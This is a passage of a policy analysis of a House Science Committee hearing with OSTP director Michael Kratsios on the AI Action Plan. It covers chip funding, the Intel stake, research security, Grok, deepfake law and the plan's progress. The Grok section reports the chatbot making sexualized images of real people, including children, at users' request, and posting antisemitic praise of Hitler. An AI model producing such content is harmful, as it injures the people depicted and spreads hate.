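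Commerce gave little public explanation for the termination. A brief update to NIST's *Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2024) announced it and promised other investments in the chip industry. Lofgren and Stevens saw a possible reason in NIST's new invitation for research proposals, under which companies would give the government shares or intellectual property in return for funding. They compared this to a venture capital fund and thought it would attract start-ups but put off the large companies that lead the American chip industry.

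They also objected on legal grounds. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided money for at least one Manufacturing USA institute for semiconductors, and they asked how Commerce would meet that obligation without SMART USA. They wanted an answer by January 15, the day after the hearing.

Foushee asked Kratsios why the government had canceled the award, and whether punishing "purple states", where neither party dominates, mattered more than chip jobs. Kratsios did not know the details and offered to get her an answer from Lutnick. When she asked how the cancellation would help the United States compete with China, he said no president had done more for American semiconductors than Trump. He cited new chip factories and said Commerce's CHIPS office was "humming".

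New factories and shared research meet different needs, so one does not make up for the loss of the other. But Foushee offered no evidence that North Carolina's politics influenced the decision. The new preference for deals with individual companies is a more likely explanation, though Commerce could have settled the question by giving its reasons.

The administration has continued to fund chip research. In October 2026, Commerce announced up to $389 million for four companies working on power semiconductors and related materials, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). A month later, it announced up to $38 million for Diraq, a quantum computing company, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026). Together, these awards could be worth about one and a half times what SMART USA lost. But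 a company can keep its research results to itself, whereas SMART USA's partners would have shared the use of its technology.

### The government's stake in Intel

Zoe Lofgren, the full committee's senior Democrat, objected to the government buying shares in companies. In her opening statement, she said the government owned nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel, making it the largest shareholder. It also held shares in rare-earth mining companies and was negotiating with quantum computing companies. The AI Action Plan promotes free markets, but Lofgren called the share purchases "socialism" and asked how they differed from Chinese state capitalism. She said the government had previously taken such stakes only during wars or economic crises.

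Kratsios never responded, because Lofgren spent her question time on another subject and no one else asked him about Intel. The administration had defended the deal when announcing it in August 2025. The government paid $8.9 billion for the shares, mostly with CHIPS Act grants that Intel had been promised but had not yet received. Lutnick argued that taxpayers should get something in return for money that Biden had planned to give away. If Intel recovers, the government can sell its shares at a profit.

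This is a reasonable answer to a complaint about cost, but Lofgren objected to the government's role in the market. As a shareholder, the government benefits when Intel does better than its competitors, and it also decides which chips those competitors can export. Investors might expect it to favor Intel even if it never does. Still, the grants already departed from free markets, and most Democrats in Congress had voted for them.

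Kratsios came closest to defending such investments when Nick Begich, an Alaska Republican, asked about China's restrictions on critical minerals. He said the Pentagon and the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act and other powers to make sure the country would have the minerals it needed in an emergency. That national security argument applies more clearly to a rare-earth mine than to a quantum computing start-up.

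### Chinese students and research security

Republicans were more concerned about China gaining from American research. Daniel Webster of Florida asked how much damage Biden had done by ending the China Initiative, a Justice Department program from Trump's first term that prosecuted economic espionage and research theft. Some of its cases against university scientists had collapsed, and critics said it encouraged suspicion of researchers of Chinese descent. Kratsios said ending it "certainly was damaging" but did not say how much. He mentioned guidance on research security that the Pentagon had issued a few days earlier.

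Other protections remained in place after the program ended. Under a memorandum from Trump's first term, institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must certify that they have a research security program that covers cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls. The CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed, added annual training and required researchers to certify that they do not belong to "malign" foreign talent programs, through which governments such as China's recruit scientists abroad.

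Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, asked what to do about 250,000 Chinese students whom American universities were "educating here and sending back there". Kratsios said his office would emphasize federal funding for American scientists with Americans working in their labs, and would make sure that in new funding announcements "we're funding American students".

That would be a major change if it became a rule. Some federal fellowships are already closed to most foreign students, but a professor with an ordinary research grant can usually hire the best applicant from any country. McKenzie reported that it was unclear whether Kratsios meant new citizenship requirements, and that OSTP did not respond when asked. COSSA's *Kratsios Defends Federal AI Standards in House Science Committee Hearing* noted concern among researchers that the administration intended to restrict foreign scientists.

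McCormick's question was based on the assumption that the students go home. Those who stay may work for American companies or universities, so the United States could lose some of the talent it doesn't want China to have if it bans funding for them.

The House committee's July 2026 summary of research security rules did not include a citizenship requirement for students paid from federal grants. Trump had separately ordered senior political appointees in August 2025 to review discretionary grants. According to COSSA's *House and Senate Committees Hold Hearings on the State of American Science*, the two parties disagreed at a July hearing about whether this order and a proposed White House budget office rule on grants were helping American science.

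At the same hearing, Democrats asked Kratsios about reports that White House officials were taking part in NSF's reviews of research proposals and that some of the agency's money was going elsewhere. FedScoop reported that Kratsios denied the allegations but did not give details. The National Science Board, which oversees NSF and approves its major awards, could not look into the allegations because Trump had dismissed all 22 members in April and every seat was still vacant in early July.

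## Grok in government and AI-made sexual images

The sharpest exchange at the hearing was about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In early January 2026, users of Musk's social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, and it produced sexualized images of them. Lofgren put the number in the thousands, and The New York Times later reported estimates in the millions.

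Federal agencies already had access to Grok. In September 2025, the General Services Administration announced that any agency could use two Grok models for 42 cents until March 2027 (GSA, 2025). FedScoop reported that the agreement followed delays linked to controversies at xAI. The Pentagon signed its own agreement in December, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. Days before the hearing, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Grok would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, "later this month" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

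### Lofgren's questions

Lofgren asked Kratsios several questions in a row, and he answered few of them:

| What Lofgren asked | What Kratsios answered |
|---|---|
| Was he involved in the decision to offer Grok to agencies? | He was not involved in GSA's procurement decisions |
| Was the GSA agreement still active? | No answer |
| Had he tried to stop agencies from using Grok until xAI fixed the problem? | No direct answer, but he said he was "not personally involved with in any way" on Grok |
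| Had he briefed Trump? | No answer |
| Had he contacted the Justice Department, GSA or the agencies that regulate communications and consumer protection? | No answer |

Lofgren said the government was "essentially" paying Musk to give people access to a tool for making child pornography. The GSA agreement brought xAI almost no money, since 100 agencies would have paid a total of $42. The agreement covered text-based reasoning models, and GSA's announcement did not mention the image feature on X. But it gave xAI a way to sell agencies more expensive subscriptions, and xAI's separate Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. Lofgren's underlying question was whether a company's conduct toward the public should affect its government business, and Kratsios did not answer it.

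### Who the safeguards apply to

Kratsios told Lofgren that misuse of AI "requires accountability", but "not necessarily blanket restrictions" on using or developing the technology. He said federal employees who misused an AI tool should lose their positions. He also cited an April 2025 memo on federal AI use from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025.

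These measures mostly apply to people other than the supplier:

| Measure | Who has to comply | What it could mean for xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline for misuse | Federal employees | Nothing |
| OMB's April 2025 memo | Federal agencies | An agency might have to stop using Grok |
| Take It Down Act, criminal ban | Anyone who publishes the images | Possible liability, but the law is unclear |
| Take It Down Act, removal duty | Online platforms, from May 2026 | X must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request |

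The users who requested the images were members of the public, so disciplining federal employees would not have prevented any of them.

OMB's memo sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses of AI, such as decisions about a person's benefits, and requires agencies to stop uses that do not meet them. In February 2026, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) and its allies sent OMB their third letter about Grok in six months. Public Citizen argued that the memo required agencies to stop using Grok because xAI had not controlled a foreseeable risk of severe harm. That argument is stronger for an agency that uses Grok to decide benefit claims than for one that uses it to summarize reports. The memo could not make xAI change its public product in either case.

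The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. The act leaves child pornography to older laws. It does not ban making an intimate image without publishing it, or supplying the tool used to make one.

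Grok posted images on X in reply to users, so a prosecutor might argue that xAI had published them. But the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the act does not define "publish" and leaves open how its removal duty fits with Section 230, which protects platforms from many claims over users' posts. American Action Forum, a policy group, warned before the act passed that Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal charges, so a court might hold a platform responsible for what its users post. According to TechYes' *Take it down act notice removal social media deepfake* (2026), some of Grok's images may not be explicit enough for the act to cover.

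Reader Supported News' *House Democrats Probe Musk and Grok Over Nonconsensual Undressing on X* reported that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who co-wrote the act, said many of the posts were in "clear violation" of it. That leaves open whether the user, xAI or both broke the law.

Kratsios had a point about blanket restrictions, because most uses of an image tool are harmless. But a company can also block particular requests, which prevents the harm, whereas the measures Kratsios cited mostly punish someone or remove an image afterward. X began blocking particular requests shortly after the hearing, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Science Democrats Slam Musk for Grok's Creation of Illicit Images* (2026), though they saw no sign that the change covered the separate Grok app.

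### Antisemitic posts and the neutrality order

Laura Friedman, a California Democrat, raised a different problem with Grok. In July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved the chatbot "significantly", and within days it praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. Friedman said Musk had a right to put his ideology into his own product, but asked whether the government should reward him with contracts that spread it through federal agencies.

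Kratsios said he was not familiar with the decisions to buy Grok, but that agencies buying large language models now had to follow an OMB policy. Friedman then asked him to commit to ending partnerships with AI companies that "flagrantly violate basic decency" or break the law. He replied that federal employees who misuse AI should be held accountable, but did not address the partnerships with companies.

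Mike Haridopolos, a Florida Republican, defended Musk by saying that Musk's Starlink satellites were helping Iranians get free access to information, which also helped Jews because Iran's government was their longtime enemy. He added that SpaceX had ended American reliance on Russia for trips to space. These achievements are little evidence that Grok gives accurate answers, though they may be good reasons to buy satellite service or rockets from Musk's companies.

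The policy Kratsios mentioned puts into effect the "Preventing Woke AI" order of July 2025. The order's two principles are:

- Truth-seeking: a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: a model should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

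OMB issued its guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. New contracts must require compliance with both principles. A company that breaks them and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. The guidance's contract requirement applies directly to the supplier, unlike the measures Kratsios cited to Lofgren.

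Friedman and Trump both start from the concern that developers can put their own politics into a model. Trump's order uses diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example, but its wording also covers bias in the other direction. A federal version of Grok that praised Hitler would be hard to reconcile with either principle.

It is less clear that the posts on X broke the rules for federal contracts. The principles apply to the model an agency buys, but xAI blamed the posts on a change to the software around its public chatbot, not on the underlying model. Friedman quoted Grok's explanation that Musk's "recent tweaks" had "dialed down the woke filters", but this is weak evidence because chatbots can make up plausible explanations of their own design. Proving that xAI deliberately built in a political view would require the company's internal instructions and test results.

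OMB's guidance relies heavily on companies to provide such evidence. At a minimum, a supplier gives the agency documents about the model and its acceptable uses, and provides a way for users to report bad answers. An agency could learn more by asking Grok and its competitors the same historical questions and comparing their answers.

The GSA agreement also predates the guidance. Trump's order required agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts only where practicable, and allowed exceptions for national security systems, which could matter for the Pentagon. GSA was still working on its standard AI contract clause in August 2026. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the revised draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

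### What the plan recommends on deepfakes

Lofgren also said in her opening statement that the AI Action Plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI". She said the administration had failed to act even on the risks the plan did address, such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio).

The plan mentions the Take It Down Act and says more action is needed, but its three recommendations on deepfakes are all about legal evidence:

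- NIST should consider turning its program for evaluating deepfake detectors into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark.
- The Justice Department should advise agencies that decide legal cases to consider a standard for evidence that may be fake.
- The Justice Department should comment on any proposed changes to the federal rules of evidence that concern deepfakes.

These could help a judge decide whether a recording is genuine, but they would do little for a woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself online, because she already knows it is fake and needs it taken down. Lofgren was therefore largely right about sexual deepfakes, though Trump had signed a law against publishing them before the plan came out.

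Lofgren's broader criticism went too far. The plan calls for research on AI control, tests of frontier models, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA that could be used to make a biological weapon. It covers harms to individuals from consumer products in much less depth, and has no recommendation on chatbots that encourage users to kill themselves, an example Lofgren mentioned.

### Grok's government business since January

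Lofgren and 11 other Democrats on the committee wrote to Musk on January 16, asking why he had allowed Grok to make the images. She had invited Republicans to join, but none signed. Another group of House Democrats sent Musk 11 questions and asked for answers by March 5. In the minority, they could not force him to answer, but Democrats could issue subpoenas after taking control in January 2027.

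Senate Democrats focused on the Pentagon. In February, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) published a letter asking what limits the department placed on its use of AI, citing the sexual images and the antisemitic posts. In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published a letter to Hegseth about reports that the Pentagon had given Grok access to classified systems despite concerns at the National Security Agency and GSA. Warren feared that Grok could leak military plans.

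Grok joined GenAI.mil on August 31, seven months later than Hegseth had promised. The Pentagon approved it there for sensitive but unclassified information, according to *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Jamison, 2026). The Pentagon also suggested using it for market research and supply chains. The platform already had 1.7 million users, though many may never choose Grok over the other models.

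GSA does not appear to have ended its own agreement, which is due to expire in March 2027. It acted quickly against another supplier, Anthropic, which had sought limits on military uses of its models. On February 27, GSA (2026) announced that it was removing Anthropic from its purchasing lists, after Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology. A federal court blocked Trump's directive a month later, and GSA then reversed the removal. The administration was willing to drop an AI company over a dispute about its conduct, but did not do so over Grok.

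### Enforcement and lawsuits

The Take It Down Act's removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026, and the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignored removal requests. The FTC had sent a reminder to X and other companies the week before, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026).

The FTC then sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It said the companies appeared to have no process for removing images and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In the letters, the FTC did not formally find that any company had broken the law. It objected only to the missing removal process, so a company could comply and continue to sell its tool.

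In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still asking victims to report such platforms. The commission does not appear to have announced a penalty against X by early December. TechYes reported that the Justice Department counted one conviction under the criminal ban in the act's first year, that of an Ohio man who used sexual deepfakes to harass people.

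Some users have faced the accountability that Kratsios wanted. In *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) reported that police had arrested several people for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. People depicted in Grok's images have sued xAI, so whether the company is also responsible is a question for the courts. California's attorney general also opened an investigation in January.

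Minnesota has tried to ban nudification technology itself, and xAI sued in July to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemned the tools but thought the ban was so broad it violated free speech rights. The child-safety exception in the administration's proposed federal law might not protect a ban that also covers images of adults.

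Congress has considered strengthening victims' right to sue. Since 2022, federal law has let people sue over the publication of their intimate images, but the Congressional Research Service found it unsettled whether the law covers deepfakes. The day before Kratsios testified, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act without a recorded vote. Roll Call reported that the bill would let victims sue X and other platforms over the creation and distribution of intimate deepfakes. Victims could then seek damages without waiting for a prosecutor or the FTC to act. The House does not appear to have passed the bill by early December, leaving little time before the current Congress ends.

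## How much of the plan has been carried out

Kratsios reported "tremendous progress" on all the plan's priorities, but he did not say what counts as execution. The term could cover both a president signing an order about data centers and a company starting to operate one, which may happen years apart.

### Five stages of execution

It helps to separate five stages:

- Order: the president or an agency head tells officials to do something.
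- Request for comments: an agency asks the public or industry for information.
- Program: an agency has put people and rules in place and begun to work with applicants or partners.
- Money spent: someone has paid for the work.
- Result: something has changed outside the government. For example, a data center has power or a worker has a new skill.

An action can skip stages or take them in a different order. Some recommendations call only for a document, so publishing it completes them. Others take much longer. For example, the plan recommended investing in automated laboratories that scientists can operate remotely, and NSF offered up to $100 million for a network of them, according to the hearing charter. By August 2026, NSF had announced a $400 million network, with $380 million coming from its own budget. Experiments that scientists could not have run without the network would count as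 a result.

The table places each action in the written statement at the stage it had reached on the day of the hearing:

| Action | Stage on January 14, 2026 | What was still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information on AI rules | Request for comments | A changed federal rule |
| Genesis Mission | Program, just starting | The list of challenges, a working platform and the first research projects |
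| Clearing red tape for AI construction | Order | A data center in the faster permitting process |
| New energy capacity | Money spent, by companies | Evidence that federal action had increased it |
| Nuclear power | Money spent, on research and demonstrations | Commercial small modular reactors and fusion plants |
| Opposition to global AI governance | None, because it is a diplomatic position | A proposal that other governments dropped or changed |
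| American AI Exports Program | Program, just starting | A request for proposals, chosen packages and sales |
| Pledge to America's Youth | Program, with resources promised by companies | Figures on how many students and teachers benefited |

No item in the table had clearly produced a result. That is normal for a plan less than six months old, and Kratsios could fairly say that work had begun on many parts of it. But he called the removal of red tape "enormously successful" when it had not yet gone beyond orders.

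Kratsios also left out some stronger evidence. The hearing charter describes a project led by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI to build open AI models for science. NSF had committed $75 million to the project and Nvidia $77 million. Under questioning, he mentioned NSF's funding for open models only in general terms.

### The Wilson Center's count

The most complete measure of the plan's progress comes from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Its audit covers all 103 recommendations up to August 27, 2026, and credits progress only where the public can verify it:

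| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

By the cutoff, agencies had completed or partly implemented 61 recommendations, or about 59%. The number completed was probably lower when Kratsios testified seven months earlier.

"Completed" here means that the administration had finished a public administrative output, such as guidance or a purchasing program, whether or not it worked. GSA, for example, set up a purchasing toolbox that gives agencies access to commercial AI systems at negotiated prices. The Wilson Center calls this one of the clearest outputs under the plan's innovation pillar. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that GSA and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from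 their AI purchases. These agencies may therefore find AI easier to buy without making better purchasing decisions.

Agencies may have completed some of the 33 recommendations whose progress cannot be publicly verified. For example, the plan tells intelligence agencies and others to collect information on foreign AI projects that matter to national security, and if they are doing this well, they will not publish the details. By the audit's definition of completed, the true figure could be anywhere from 7 recommendations (7%), if agencies had finished none of the 33, to 40 (39%), if they had finished all of them.

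### What the count leaves out

The count gives every recommendation the same weight, so a short guidance document counts as much as a national program to build power lines. "Partly implemented" also covers work at very different stages. NIST had published only a first draft of its security advice for AI data centers. NSF's shared computing resource for researchers had already supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with help from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors.

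The count also doesn't show whether the plan caused the progress. Some of the work began before the plan came out, including the Energy Department's search for data center sites and NSF's shared computing resource, which launched in 2024 under Biden.

A count of completed recommendations also leaves out policies that go beyond the plan or against it, so the count could rise each month even if an administration's most important AI decisions had little to do with the recommendations. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, argued that the White House's response to security weaknesses had "veered from" the plan and created uncertainty in the market.

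The Wilson Center's audit is sympathetic to the plan, which it says "rightly considers the AI ecosystem as a whole". It excuses the slow pace of construction and cites industry confusion about benchmarks as the reason for the lack of evidence that agencies use CAISI's model evaluations. It also states that Trump had made no major revisions to Biden's export controls on advanced chips, which is debatable after the January rule on H200 sales to China.

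These sympathies do not seem to have softened the main finding. The author saw much more evidence of guidance, task forces and announcements than of trained workers, finished infrastructure or completed sales. Agencies had done better on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing something themselves than on those that required money from Congress, construction, or agreement from companies and foreign governments.

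Some of the audit is already out of date, since Commerce did not choose its 33 export consortia until November.

### Other attempts to track the plan

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an online tracker of the plan's main provisions. For each provision, the tracker lists who is responsible, who supports them and what type of action the plan calls for, but not whether anyone has taken that action (CSET, 2025). CSET last updated the data on November 6, 2025, before the Genesis Mission and the order on state AI laws. The tracker also gives the plan's release date as July 31 instead of July 23.

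CSET's tracker is still useful for holding officials to account. Kratsios often referred members to other departments, and the tracker helps show which department should answer. Combining it with the Wilson Center's audit could show both who is responsible for a recommendation and how far it has progressed.

Trade publications have mostly listed government actions. Less than two weeks before the hearing, *White House AI Action Plan* (Edwards, 2026) described the order on state laws, new guidance on buying AI, and AI strategies from the health, veterans and state departments. These were all documents, and Edwards did not count how many recommendations agencies had finished.

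By the plan's first anniversary in July 2026, more programs were operating. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* included the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, which had more than 1.5 million users in June. That usage is better evidence of execution than a strategy document, though it doesn't show whether the platform helped its users. The article also counted the Genesis Mission among the plan's achievements, although the plan had not recommended it. It suggested that attention might now shift from launching programs to measuring their outcomes.

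The administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, presents its progress through executive orders, fact sheets, remarks and articles. These show what the White House has announced, but it is hard to tell from them how much of the plan remains to be carried out.

### Three recommendations that have fallen behind

Kratsios's written statement did not mention these three recommendations:

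- National AI research plan: OSTP was to lead an update of the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal spending on AI research. NSF announced a request for comments in April 2025, but OSTP does not appear to have published the update by early December 2026.
- A market for computing time: the plan wanted start-ups and universities to be able to buy computing power at the current price (a spot market) or fix a price for later use (a forward market). The Wilson Center found that the government had created neither, though Nvidia and six financial institutions had signed preliminary agreements to finance computing infrastructure privately.
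- Screening of synthetic DNA orders: the plan wanted federally funded laboratories to buy only from suppliers that check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences, such as parts of a deadly virus. A 2024 framework already requires some screening, but the Wilson Center found no replacement with the stronger enforcement the plan requested.

The research plan matters most for judging Kratsios, because his own office, OSTP, was responsible for it. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reported in August that OSTP still owed an AI plan, probably this one. For DNA screening, OSTP was also supposed to bring suppliers together to share information about suspicious customers, so that a customer turned away by one company could not order from another. The Wilson Center found no sign of this, but noted that some of the work may not be public.

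The lack of a market for computing time is easier to excuse, because computing time is harder to trade than oil or wheat. An hour on one chip is not equivalent to an hour on another, and a buyer may need thousands of connected chips at once. Researchers also gained some access to computing through NSF's shared resource, but that resource depends on what agencies and companies contribute. A market would let a start-up buy what it needs.

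### Who runs AI policy now

In January, Kratsios described himself and his team as the plan's coordinators. By late 2026, other officials were leading much of the White House's work on AI.

This began before the AI czar changed in October. According to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, had been the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, managing the departments and agencies that worked on AI policy. The White House (2026) announced on November 6 that Stephen Miller would succeed her as chief of staff.

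Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar on October 4. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that Clayton would lead the new Super Intelligence Force and coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members of the force. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would also lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

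The group has 120 days to do its work. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the group would bring the administration's scattered AI work "under one roof", but that its members disagreed about regulation. Bessent and Wiles had encouraged some oversight of new models, while David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worried that rules would slow development or reduce competition. Scott Kupor, the group's co-chair and head of the government's human resources agency, said one outcome might be dividing AI regulation among existing agencies. Kratsios had recommended much the same to the subcommittee.

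Kratsios was still OSTP director in November, when *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (Donovan, 2026) disputed his recent claims about American science, including that it is slowing down. No one appears to have announced that his office has lost responsibility for the AI Action Plan. He may also have gained influence over model testing, if CAISI officials are moving to the White House as reported.

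OSTP's position as coordinator looks weaker than it did in January. The office depends on other departments believing that it speaks for the president, and a department that dislikes one of its deadlines can now appeal to a group that includes the vice president and the Treasury secretary. OSTP may continue to track the plan's individual recommendations while Clayton's group handles the most contentious questions, such as how to review frontier models. Kratsios could then update Congress on the plan's progress, but not on the direction of AI policy.

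### No duty to report progress

No law appears to require regular progress reports on the AI Action Plan. Trump's order calling for the plan set no schedule for reporting on it afterward. At the January hearing, members of Congress got some information, but only about the actions Kratsios chose to mention and those they had time to ask about.

Some related work does have reporting requirements. The CHIPS and Science Act requires OSTP to send Congress a science and innovation strategy after each National Security Strategy, and Stan reported that OSTP published one in August 2026. The strategy lists AI among 15 critical technology areas but does not report on the plan's 103 recommendations or mention open-weight models, which the plan had promised to encourage. The Genesis Mission's yearly report goes to the president and covers only that program.

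The Wilson Center suggested that Congress require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations. Lawmakers could add this requirement to the renewal of the National AI Initiative Act. To be useful, the report would need to cover both announcements and results, such as how many workers finished a course and how much sooner data centers got their permits. It could also list the recommendations the administration had dropped, so that readers would not mistake a change of policy for a delay.
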